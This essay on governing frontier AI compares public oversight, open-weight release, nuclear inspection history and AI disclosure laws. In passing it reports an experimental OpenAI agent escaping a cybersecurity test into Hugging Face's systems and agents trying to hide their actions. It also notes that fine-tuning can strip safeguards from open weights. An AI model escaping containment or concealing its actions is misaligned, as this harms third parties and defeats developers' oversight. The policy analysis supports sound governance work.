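# Public oversight and open ecosystems as governance tools for frontier AI: what they can and cannot guarantee

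## Frontier AI, its weights, and who can see inside it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. General-purpose means a single model can write software, summarise a contract and translate a letter, whereas most earlier AI programs did one job. In late 2026 the most capable public models come from American companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai are some months behind.

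Many proposals for governing these models rely on two tools. The first is public oversight, where people outside the company can oversee it through disclosure, audits, government powers or public ownership. The second is open release, where the developer publishes the model so that anyone can download, study and change it. Both depend on who can see inside an AI system and who can act on what they see, which in turn depends on how developers build and sell the system.

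### Weights, training and safeguards

A model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and its behavior depends on the strength of the connections between them. Each strength is a number called a weight, or parameter. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Wire China (2026).

A training program, rather than an engineer, sets a model's weights. It feeds the network an example, measures the error in the output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. Anyone who has the resulting file and enough computers can run the model. Understanding the file is much harder because nothing in it marks which numbers store knowledge of chemistry and which store knowledge of French, so people find out what a model can do mostly by running it.

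The first and most expensive stage is pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the scientific evidence, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the resources to build a leading system from scratch now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on new data to change how the model behaves. A developer might add radiology images to make the model better at reading scans, or reward the answers that people rate highly and penalise the rest. Developers use the same methods to train a model to refuse requests for help with making a nerve agent, for example.

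That refusal is a safeguard inside the weights. Other safeguards sit around the model, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests and answers, or monitoring that picks out suspicious accounts. A model is therefore distinct from the system built around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing.

A filter works only while requests pass through it. Refusals trained into a model remain when its weights are shared, but further fine-tuning can undo them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, warn that malicious users can remove safeguards this way and pass the altered copy on to many others. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals unintentionally. The largest open-weight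 models take substantial computing power and skill to run and retrain, which offers some protection, so Tse and colleagues expect the danger at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Smaller models lack this protection, since some of them run on a personal device.

### A service and a download

With a closed model, customers send requests to computers that the developer controls and receive only the answers. Because the weights stay on those computers, the developer can refuse a customer, log requests, tighten a filter overnight for everybody, or withdraw the model.

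An open-weight model is a file that anyone can copy and run without any contact with the developer. The developer therefore cannot see what people do with it or trace misuse to its source, and a repaired version helps only those who choose to install it. A company can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot recall them once others have downloaded them. For many users, this independence is the reason to choose an open-weight model. The same lack of contact that prevents the developer from monitoring use also protects privacy, so a hospital can keep patient data on its own premises. A small firm can also adapt the model to a language that the big developers neglect.

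Most developers who publish a model's weights keep its training data and code private, so the term "open source", which journalists often use for these models, is loose. A fully open model also includes its training code and enough information about its data for others to study how it was made.

DeepSeek runs a website and a paid service and also publishes weights, so it can offer the same model as a service and as a download. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes a policy under which the company assesses the two separately. Before it publishes weights, it must test the model without the safeguards of its own service. This is sensible because anyone who downloads the weights could run the model without those safeguards.

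### Who knows what about a closed model

Suppose a company finishes training a closed model in March, has its engineers use it for their own work from then on, and starts selling it in June. The company holds the training data, the weights, every intermediate version, the results of its own tests (including those it will never publish) and the logs of what the model did inside the firm. In May a government institute gets access for a few weeks and tests whether the model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The company may keep adjusting the model afterwards, in which case the version it sells differs from the one the institute tested. Customers see only the model's answers and whatever documents the company publishes. If a group of accounts starts using the model for fraud in July, only the company's monitoring records contain the traces.

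A real case from December 2026 has the same layers. Three American security agencies announced that AI developers had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in current use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that the statement doesn't name the affected systems. The agencies and the companies assessed the discoveries together, and the agencies concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publicly backed the agencies' call to upgrade encryption. So the developers know what they found, the agencies know what the developers told them, and a bank's customers know that something was disclosed. There may be an excellent reason for not naming the systems, since identifying a weak cipher helps anyone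 who wants to break it, but the public has to take the reassuring conclusion on trust.

Outsiders know least about the models that developers use internally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* singles out this internal deployment as a gap in the evidence. The gap matters because developers use their own products heavily. According to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, Anthropic's coding tool produces 80% of the company's code.

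### Harm before release

Models that only produced text were more or less harmless until somebody could buy them. Developers now connect models to software that lets them plan, run code and use the web, and call the combination an agent. An agent can do damage wherever it has access, including during testing and internal use. Hall (2026) recounts in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* how, in the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model with no customer involved broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the agent's permissions and the sealed environment in which it runs.

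A model's weights can also be stolen before its release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' policies by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists protecting the weights from unauthorised access as one of the components, alongside capability thresholds and deployment safeguards.

Oversight that begins at release therefore comes late, sometimes after the harm has occurred. Open release has the same limit, because outsiders cannot examine the weights until the developer publishes them.

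### Two families of proposals

Outside oversight is meant to address the imbalance of knowledge just described. The company holds nearly all the facts about its model, and it has commercial reasons to move quickly and present those facts favorably. Someone without those incentives should also see the facts and be able to act on them. Proposals differ in how much access and power they give overseers. A law might require the company to publish its safety tests. An auditor might check the company's claims against records the public never sees, or an evaluator might work inside the company with nearly the same access as its staff. A government might gain the power to delay a release, citizens might get a say in the rules, or the state might own a developer outright. All of these proposals depend on someone granting or compelling access, and on overseers skilled enough to use it.

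The case for open release is that people who already have the model can examine it without anyone's permission. According to Tse and colleagues, they can compare the developer's claims with the model's behaviour, attack it with the same tools a criminal would have, and study its internal workings in ways a paid service does not allow. Openness also spreads the ability to build and judge AI beyond a few firms. However, it gives criminals the same file, and that file provides evidence only about the model, not about how the company used it or which warnings its staff raised.

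Public oversight and open ecosystems can conflict as governance tools. An order to withdraw a dangerous model, or an audit of how a company monitors its customers, works only if the developer still controls the model. Tse and colleagues ran into this problem when adapting a general risk framework to open weights, because many of its procedures depended on the developer being able to limit access, monitor use or roll back a release.

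### The camps

The companies that publish weights are now largely Chinese. Lambert (2026) writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the open models people discussed were once almost always Meta's Llamas, but by February 2026 they all came from China. Openness also has strong American support, and 235 companies signed a letter defending it in July 2026. Some advocates doubt that restriction could work at all. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that holding back American developers would do little to stop malicious actors elsewhere from getting comparable models. He also objected to leaving the most powerful systems with a few companies.

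The closed laboratories keep the weights of their best models private, which lets them restrict use and change safeguards as new risks appear. Their positions on openness differ. OpenAI signed the July letter, and Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists OpenAI and Google models among those with downloadable weights. Anthropic did not sign. It says it has never advocated a ban, but it warns of cyberattacks and biological attacks and wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which one developer trains its model on the outputs of another's.

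Many safety researchers need open weights for their work but also worry about who else will use them. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study offensive uses of AI find it much harder to get special access to closed models than those who study defence. Others worry most about the speed of AI development. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development.

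Governments want security, industry and influence abroad, and these goals sometimes conflict. In a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Xi Jinping urged his audience to encourage open source and warned about the pace of AI. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) says that Chinese state support contributed substantially to the success of the country's open-weight models, but that this support is not guaranteed to last. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the US government should pay for safer American open models because a ban would leave the field to China.

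Civil society groups have no power to compel developers, so they publish assessments of them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades developers on safety. Anthropic came first, and xAI (United States), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (Europe) failed.

### How far apart open and closed models are

The lag is how many months the best open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, reports a lag of around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, measured on an index that combines many tests. The lag is longer for cyber skills alone.

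The newest general estimate of how far open models trail closed ones is from 3 December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open model's score on an index built for comparison over time and counts the days since a public closed model first reached that score. The leading open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

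Some observers expect the gap to widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* mentions a forecast that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as the United States tightens access to chips and closed laboratories defend themselves against distillation. Raschka's measurements do not show this yet, so about three months is the better figure for now.

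The figure covers only public models. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the time between a company first developing a capability and anyone being able to download it is longer, by an amount outsiders cannot measure. The figure will also hold only if open developers keep publishing their best work. DeepSeek's new policy bars it from releasing the weights of models in its highest risk tier without documented evidence of a safety margin.

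Different people need different assurances about frontier AI. A government that has just learned of a dangerous capability in a closed model may have only a few months to prepare before the capability spreads. A hospital running a downloaded model needs to know whether the copies on its own machines are sound. Someone harmed by an AI agent that escaped from a test will want to know who is responsible for the damage. Which assurances can outside oversight and open release each give, to whom, and on what conditions?

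## What it means to guarantee safety, and the example of nuclear inspection

The government, the hospital and the injured party might all ask for a "guarantee" of safety, but they want different things, so it helps to distinguish four meanings of the word.

An outcome guarantee is an assurance that a particular harm will not occur. For example, a microwave oven has a switch that cuts the power when the door opens, so nobody can burn a hand by reaching into a running oven. Such guarantees are rare because they need a mechanism that people understand well enough to rule out exceptions. An AI developer could try to provide one by running an agent on computers with no connection to the outside world. OpenAI also tried to contain an experimental model during a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026, but the model got out and into Hugging Face.

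A detection guarantee is an assurance that somebody will notice a breach. A smoke alarm, for example, alerts people to a fire but does not put it out. A developer gives a similar assurance if it logs every connection its agents make and alerts a staff member within five minutes when an agent contacts an unfamiliar machine.

A process guarantee is an assurance that people will follow a procedure. In many pharmacies, for example, a second person checks the label before the medicine leaves the counter. DeepSeek's rule that it must test a model without its own service's safeguards before publishing the weights is also a process guarantee. The company could follow that rule exactly and still release a dangerous model, because any test covers only a small part of what a model can do.

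A remedy guarantee is an assurance that someone will be held responsible for harm after it happens. With compulsory car insurance, an injured pedestrian is compensated even if the driver has no money. If a law made developers pay for the damage their agents do to other people's computers, a company in Hugging Face's position would be compensated too. This kind of guarantee would help far less after an engineered epidemic, because the damages would exceed what any developer owns.

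People often substitute one kind of guarantee for another. A minister asks whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and the company replies that it completed every step of its safety policy. The reply may be true, but it describes a process, and the minister asked about an outcome. A lock that stops a curious child may not stop a locksmith, so it also matters how likely a guarantee is to hold, and against whom.

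### Seeing, judging, deciding and compelling

Transparency, audit, oversight and control are just as easy to confuse. They differ in who sees the evidence, who judges it, who decides what to do next, and who can compel the developer to do it.

| | Who sees | Who judges | Who decides | Who can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Anyone, as far as the developer publishes | Anyone | The developer | Nobody, though a law may compel the publication itself |
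| Audit | An independent party, including private records | The auditor, against a standard | The developer | Nobody, unless a law or contract attaches consequences |
| Oversight | A body that answers to the public, or the public itself | The overseer | The developer day to day, the overseer when it orders a correction | The overseer, within its legal powers |
| Control | The controller | The controller | The controller | The controller |

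Suppose a government institute tests a closed model in May and finds that it gives real help with cyberattacks. If the institute can only tell the company, it has carried out an audit, and the company may still start selling the model in June. If the institute could also legally delay the sale, it would be an overseer. A ministry that owned the company would have control and could have decided not to train the model. But more power is not always better, because a ministry that runs a developer has to assess its own work. Congress eventually split the US Atomic Energy Commission over this kind of conflict.

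### Oversight as a chain

For oversight to prevent a harm, somebody has to see the hazard, judge it correctly and act on that judgment, and the action has to work. If any one of these steps fails, the harm goes ahead.

Some invented numbers make the consequence plain. A model has picked up a dangerous skill, and the overseer has a 0.9 chance of seeing the evidence. Having seen it, the overseer has a 0.8 chance of recognising how serious it is. Having recognised that, the overseer has a 0.7 chance of acting, because acting means delaying a product and facing the company's lawyers. The action, once taken, works with probability 0.9. The chance that oversight prevents the harm is

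0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.45.

Each step seems fairly reliable, but the whole chain fails more often than it works. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so 0.7 is the chance that the overseer acts after seeing the hazard and judging it correctly.

If every point of improvement costs the same, the overseer gains most by spending its next million dollars on its weakest link. Raising acting from 0.7 to 0.8 lifts the total from about 0.454 to 0.518, while raising seeing from 0.9 to 1 lifts it only to 0.504. A gain in one link is multiplied by the other three, and their product is largest when the link being improved is the weakest. But a point on seeing is still worth seven-ninths of a point on acting, so if better disclosure costs half as much per point as a government's willingness to halt a product, the money is better spent on disclosure. Seeing cannot rise above 1,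 however, so the total cannot pass 0.504 unless another link also improves.

A second, entirely independent overseer with the same odds would raise the chance of preventing the harm to about 0.70. If both overseers have to persuade the same government to act, they share the last two links, and the chance is only 0.58. This matters for AI because adding another group of testers is easier than adding another body with the power to stop a release.

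All four links must also work before the harm is done, and the last has almost no chance of working once people have downloaded the weights.

### The plan to own the dangerous parts

In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, the US State Department asked five consultants to find a way to control atomic energy internationally. They included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency. The consultants first tried to design an inspection system that would provide security by itself, and concluded unanimously that none could. Their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

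The consultants found inspection difficult because nuclear power and bomb programmes involve much of the same work. A country could do most of that work openly as peaceful industry, and other countries would have only its word about the last steps. Inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon and know as much about the operations as the operators did. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single plant that enriches uranium by diffusion. Inspectors would question staff of every rank, keep track of scientists and probably students, and constantly look for bad faith. The consultants thought this work would put off anyone good enough to do it. Inspectors would also miss a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of, and every government that suspected its neighbours would have a reason to start a secret programme.

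So the consultants proposed control in place of oversight. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the uranium mines, the refineries and the plants that make bomb material, and would do its own research to stay ahead of anyone who cheated. Nations would keep the safer activities under licence. The main attraction is that inspectors would not have to work out what an enrichment plant was for, as they would if many countries could run them, because any plant outside the Authority would be a violation.

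As part of the plan, the consultants expected the Authority to distribute "denatured" fuel that nobody could turn into a weapon. No such fuel is technically possible, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history of these negotiations written with AI in mind.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present an American plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech to the UN's atomic energy commission, he also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. He wanted no delay because, once the Authority had built plants around the world, a government that seized the one on its territory might have a bomb within twelve months, or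 sooner if it had prepared in secret. A country starting from nothing might need several years. Even so, Baruch did not claim an outcome guarantee. He quoted the American, British and Canadian leaders, who had declared in 1945 that no safeguards could by themselves provide "an effective guarantee" against a nation bent on aggression.

The Soviet Union answered with a plan to ban atomic weapons first and destroy them within three months. The veto would stay, and each state would punish violations under its own laws. At the end of 1946, ten members of the UN commission backed the report that contained Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained (Holloway, 2020, *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*). The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept Baruch's plan from going any further.

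### Why it failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that each of several causes was probably enough to produce it. Any plan had to proceed in stages, and the early stages were bound to favour someone. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources while America kept its bombs and made more. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its ore. The plan required the Soviet Union to reveal both before America decided whether to continue.

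Inspection threatened Soviet security because access wide enough to assure the United States that there was no secret bomb project would also have revealed targets for an attack. Stalin opposed foreign inspectors anyway. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the inspection problem as a trade-off between transparency and security, and find it hard to imagine any monitoring scheme that would have satisfied both sides.

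Neither government wanted the deal very much, either. Stalin was committed to building a Soviet bomb. Many American officials thought their bomb gave them diplomatic leverage and expected to keep the monopoly for years, though the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Baruch fought hardest over the veto, which probably mattered least. Critics at the time, including Wallace, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could already do whatever they thought necessary, up to declaring war. Baruch spent his effort on a voting rule, at the third link of the chain, when the two sides had not agreed to inspections.

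Zaidi and Dafoe warn against relying on the outcome of a single case, for which Soviet sources are limited. I think the mechanisms apply to other cases better than the outcome does.

A company or state that opens its data centres to inspectors may likewise expose trade secrets or potential military targets, and will ask what it gets in return.

The UN dissolved its commission in 1952, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), an essay on lessons for AI, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology. The IAEA's record offers some support for this, with one large exception.

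### A detection guarantee with numbers in it

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check whether states that have promised to use nuclear material peacefully are doing so. The agency owns no mines and does not punish anyone. In its glossary of safeguards terms, the IAEA concedes that it cannot give absolute assurance, and aims instead for credible assurance and for deterrence through the risk of early detection.

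The basic unit of nuclear inspection is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. For plutonium this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium it is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Both figures allow for losses in manufacture.

The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. Plutonium metal takes seven to ten days, and pure compounds such as plutonium oxide take one to three weeks. Plutonium still inside used reactor fuel takes one to three months, and low-enriched uranium takes three to twelve months. These worst-case estimates assume the state has already built its conversion plant, rehearsed with dummy parts and assembled everything else. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's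 *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the resulting rule that detection time should roughly match conversion time, although the agency may accept longer where it has found no sign of undeclared material. Inspectors therefore need to check separated plutonium much more often than used fuel.

The guarantee in nuclear inspection is that if at least *q* kilograms of nuclear material are diverted, inspectors will notice within *t* days with probability at least *p*. A developer's statement that it "monitors for misuse" doesn't specify how much misuse it would detect, how quickly, or with what probability.

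Much of the checking is bookkeeping. Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships 700 kg. It should have 300 kg left, and any shortfall is "material unaccounted for". If the instruments are off by 1% on the 800 kg received, that error alone is 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. Inspectors also use seals, cameras and samples, partly because cheats may try to conceal missing material. The IAEA lists methods such as false records, dummy fuel assemblies, and material borrowed from another site during an inspection.

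These measures help the agency detect and judge violations. For enforcement, its board can report a violation to the Security Council, where the veto that Baruch wanted to remove still applies.

### What Iraq left off its list

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. Through the 1980s, inspectors checked the material it had declared, mostly at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, and found it accounted for. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. One of its methods separated the isotopes with giant magnets, as American engineers had done for the Hiroshima bomb before giving the method up as inefficient. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors did not visit.

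The inspectors' earlier findings about the declared material could be accurate and still give a false picture of what nuclear material the country had. The IAEA now distinguishes the correctness of a declaration (whether the listed material is where the state says it is) from its completeness (whether the list includes all the material the state has). The agency's agreements had always covered undeclared material too, but it had concentrated on declared sites.

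Suppose, in another invented example, that inspectors catch 90% of cheating at declared sites and 5% elsewhere, and that four-fifths of the cheating happens elsewhere. Overall they catch 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 22%. Perfect inspection of the declared sites would raise the total to 24%. Keeping those sites at 90% and raising detection elsewhere to 30% would bring it to 42%. A government that knows where inspectors go will also choose where to cheat accordingly, so stricter checks at declared sites may move more of the cheating elsewhere.

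In 1993 the agency began a programme to check whether states' declarations were complete. This led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, which states can add to their existing agreements. A state that has done so must also report on its uranium mines and on material too impure for the ordinary procedures. Inspectors gain "complementary access" to places beyond those where they count declared material, and can take swabs of dust for a laboratory to test for traces of enrichment.

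For states with both agreements in force, the agency can draw its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities. It first did so in 1999. The evidence is still an absence of warning signs, so its strength depends on where the inspectors could go and how thoroughly they looked. An AI inspectorate would face the same problem with an unregistered data centre, or a model that a company used internally without disclosing it.

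### Chips, training runs and weights

Nuclear inspection works in large part because bomb material is scarce, inspectors can count it, and nobody can copy it. Barnard and colleagues observed that if atomic energy could come from clay or iron, rather than uranium, protection against its misuse would be vastly more difficult.

Advanced AI chips are the closest equivalent to nuclear material. Few factories can make them, training a leading model takes a great many, and inspectors can count them by checking serial numbers. Owning one chip also doesn't help anyone make another. But inspectors can't tell from a count whether the chips are being used to train a dangerous model or to recommend films. The number of chips needed for a given capability also falls as developers find more efficient methods, so any "significant quantity" of chips would need regular revision, unlike the 8 kg set for plutonium.

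An inspector has to catch a training run while it is happening or rely on records. The largest runs are rare because they are expensive, and they last long enough to give inspectors some time to notice them. Counting them is harder, because a developer can split a run between sites, pause it and resume later, or fine-tune an existing model. A rival can also use distillation to get part of the result with a smaller run.

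Weights are scarce only while their owner keeps them secret. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Nuclear bookkeeping reveals a theft because the stolen plutonium is missing, but copying a file leaves the original in place. The developer may notice the copying if it monitors the traffic leaving its computers, but an inspector who arrives a month later would find nothing missing. The equivalent of conversion time is short, since a thief with suitable computers ready could be running the model within days. If the thief then fine-tunes the model, a search for exact duplicates would miss the altered copy.

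Zaidi and Dafoe add several differences that make AI harder to control than nuclear weapons. Private companies lead its development and much of the economy uses it, so restrictions disrupt more. Outsiders can detect a nuclear test from abroad. Extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of striking back, but AI's strategic value has no obvious plateau, so countries may remain tempted to cheat. Zaidi and Dafoe also described AI as more public than the early nuclear programmes, but this contrast has weakened since 2021 because it no longer fits the closed laboratories.

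An agency like the IAEA could plausibly guarantee detection of large clusters of chips and the training runs on them. This would help with the first appearance of a dangerous capability, but much less with its spread once someone had published or stolen the weights. It would also need the consent of the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based. Both are among the five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offer the IAEA a list of facilities from which it selects some to inspect. The agency's conclusion for those five, reported in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, covers only the material in the selected facilities. An AI agreement on the same terms would let each government keep its most sensitive data centres off the list.

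## Transparency: what developers disclose and what disclosure achieves

The IAEA starts with a state's declaration of its own nuclear activities, then sends inspectors to check it. AI laws in California, New York and the European Union mainly require the declaration. Developers must describe how they handle dangerous capabilities, publish information about each new model and report certain accidents. Outsiders can rarely check these accounts against the company's own records, so the effect of disclosure depends heavily on what readers do with it.

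### How a published fact changes what a company does

In 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County began to display a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. A diner who sees a C in the window can eat elsewhere, and losing customers gives the owner a reason to clean the kitchen. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) call this sequence an action cycle, in which people change their behavior in response to new information, and the organisation that disclosed it notices and responds.

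The grade suits this purpose because anyone can understand it, people see it when they are choosing a restaurant, and they can usually eat somewhere else. Many disclosure policies lack these advantages. *Full Disclosure* examines eighteen disclosure policies and finds that the information is often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it is supposed to help.

The diner also has a personal interest in the grade because she will eat the food. Someone who buys an AI coding assistant bears almost none of the risk that the same model will help a stranger attack a hospital. She has little reason to change supplier after reading a safety report, and may even prefer the more capable and more dangerous model. Most of the people at risk are not customers, so they cannot switch suppliers. Disclosure therefore has to work through someone else, such as an investor who fears lawsuits,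 a journalist, or an official drafting the next law. These routes are slower, and a law can take years, while open models trail closed ones by about three months.

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study media and technology, raised a more basic objection in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). They argue that people can see inside a system without understanding it or being able to govern it. Transparency achieves little if the people who see a problem have no power over it, and a company can hide an important fact among thousands of unimportant ones. A disclosure also goes out of date as the system changes. AI weights are an extreme case, because a developer could publish all of them and readers still couldn't tell what the model would do. Ananny and Crawford recommend studying the people and institutions around a system as well as its inner workings.

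I think this objection is right about weights but weaker for simpler facts. People can understand that a company skipped its own safety test without understanding neural networks. But the point about power applies to both, since readers still cannot make the company run the test.

### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers who train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what they do about it, and how they protect unreleased weights. A risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

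The law requires a company to follow its framework but leaves most of the content to the company. For instance, the company has to describe its danger thresholds but can set them wherever it likes. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The company judges whether a change is material, so outsiders have to compare versions themselves. *Silent Revision* (2026) measures undisclosed changes in developers' frameworks.

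A large developer must also publish a report when it releases a model, summarizing its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It does not have to publish a report on a model that only its own staff use. Instead, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes more disclosure about internal use, with high-level facts for the public and secure audits for sensitive details. The paper acknowledges that companies may treat any list of proposed disclosures as the most they need to reveal. It also acknowledges that revealing how they use AI in research could intensify competition, though it describes this risk as minimal.

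New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The text in New York State Senate's *S. 8828* closely follows California's, but it requires more specific frameworks, which must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each risk. It also requires large developers to file a statement naming their main owners. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

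The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Signatories give their frameworks and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office, and publish summaries where this is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
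|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| What a company may leave out of published documents | Trade secrets, and details whose release would harm its cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The same | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken its safeguards |
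| Protection for staff who report dangers | Yes, for staff who work on the most serious risks | None in the Act itself | Signatories promise not to retaliate, and EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the AI Act |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also require a company that removes information from a published document to keep the full text for five years and to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information itself. Readers therefore know that something is missing, but can hardly tell whether it is a real trade secret or an embarrassing test result.

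The public will see even less of the incident reports. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) exempts them from the state's freedom of information law, and California has a similar exemption. Each state will publish anonymised totals once a year, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. Secrecy has some justification, since a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help someone repeat the attack. But secrecy also means a hospital can't look up whether the developer of its AI system had an incident last month.

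Both states define a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 caused no known injuries. Unless the damage reached the catastrophic threshold, the breach could qualify only under a clause about models that deceive their own developer to get around its controls, and only if the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) says that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their actions that summer, so lawyers could probably argue for or against applying the clause. If a theft of weights hurt nobody, the developer would have no duty under these rules to report it to either state, while a signatory of the European code would have to report it within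 five days.

### What companies publish in practice

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores major AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main model, including the data and computing power behind it, its risks and how people use it. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. Part of the fall is due to the 2025 edition changing its questions and adding companies such as DeepSeek and xAI, so the 2024 and 2025 averages are not directly comparable.

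The differences between companies in a single year are more informative. Companies that sell mainly to businesses, such as IBM and Writer, disclosed considerably more than those that sell to consumers. This fits the action cycle, since a bank, for example, can refuse to sign a contract until it gets the documents it wants. Five of the largest developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored in the exact middle. The index suggests that they all have reason to avoid a low score but little to gain from a high one. The index measures only disclosure, so a company could score well by thoroughly documenting a dangerous model.

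A legal duty to disclose does not ensure useful detail either. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to describe their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) examined the first responses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted disclosures, but OpenAI's is short and no more specific than saying that it also uses synthetic data. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. An author who wants to know whether Google trained on her novel learns only that the datasets "may include" copyrighted material. The paper calls this a specification gap, meaning that developers publish the required document without providing the transparency the law was meant to bring.

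### Toxic chemicals and the difference between reported and real improvement

In 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory. Factories report how much of each listed chemical they release every year, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures but the inventory doesn't limit releases. It resembles AI disclosure more closely than restaurant grades do, because a factory's neighbors, like most of the people a frontier model could harm, are rarely its customers.

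Companies responded anyway. In 1988, Monsanto's chief executive promised to cut the company's toxic air emissions by 90%. The first public figures came out in June 1989, and the economist James Hamilton later calculated that the companies listed lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value that day. Reported releases of the chemicals originally covered fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999.

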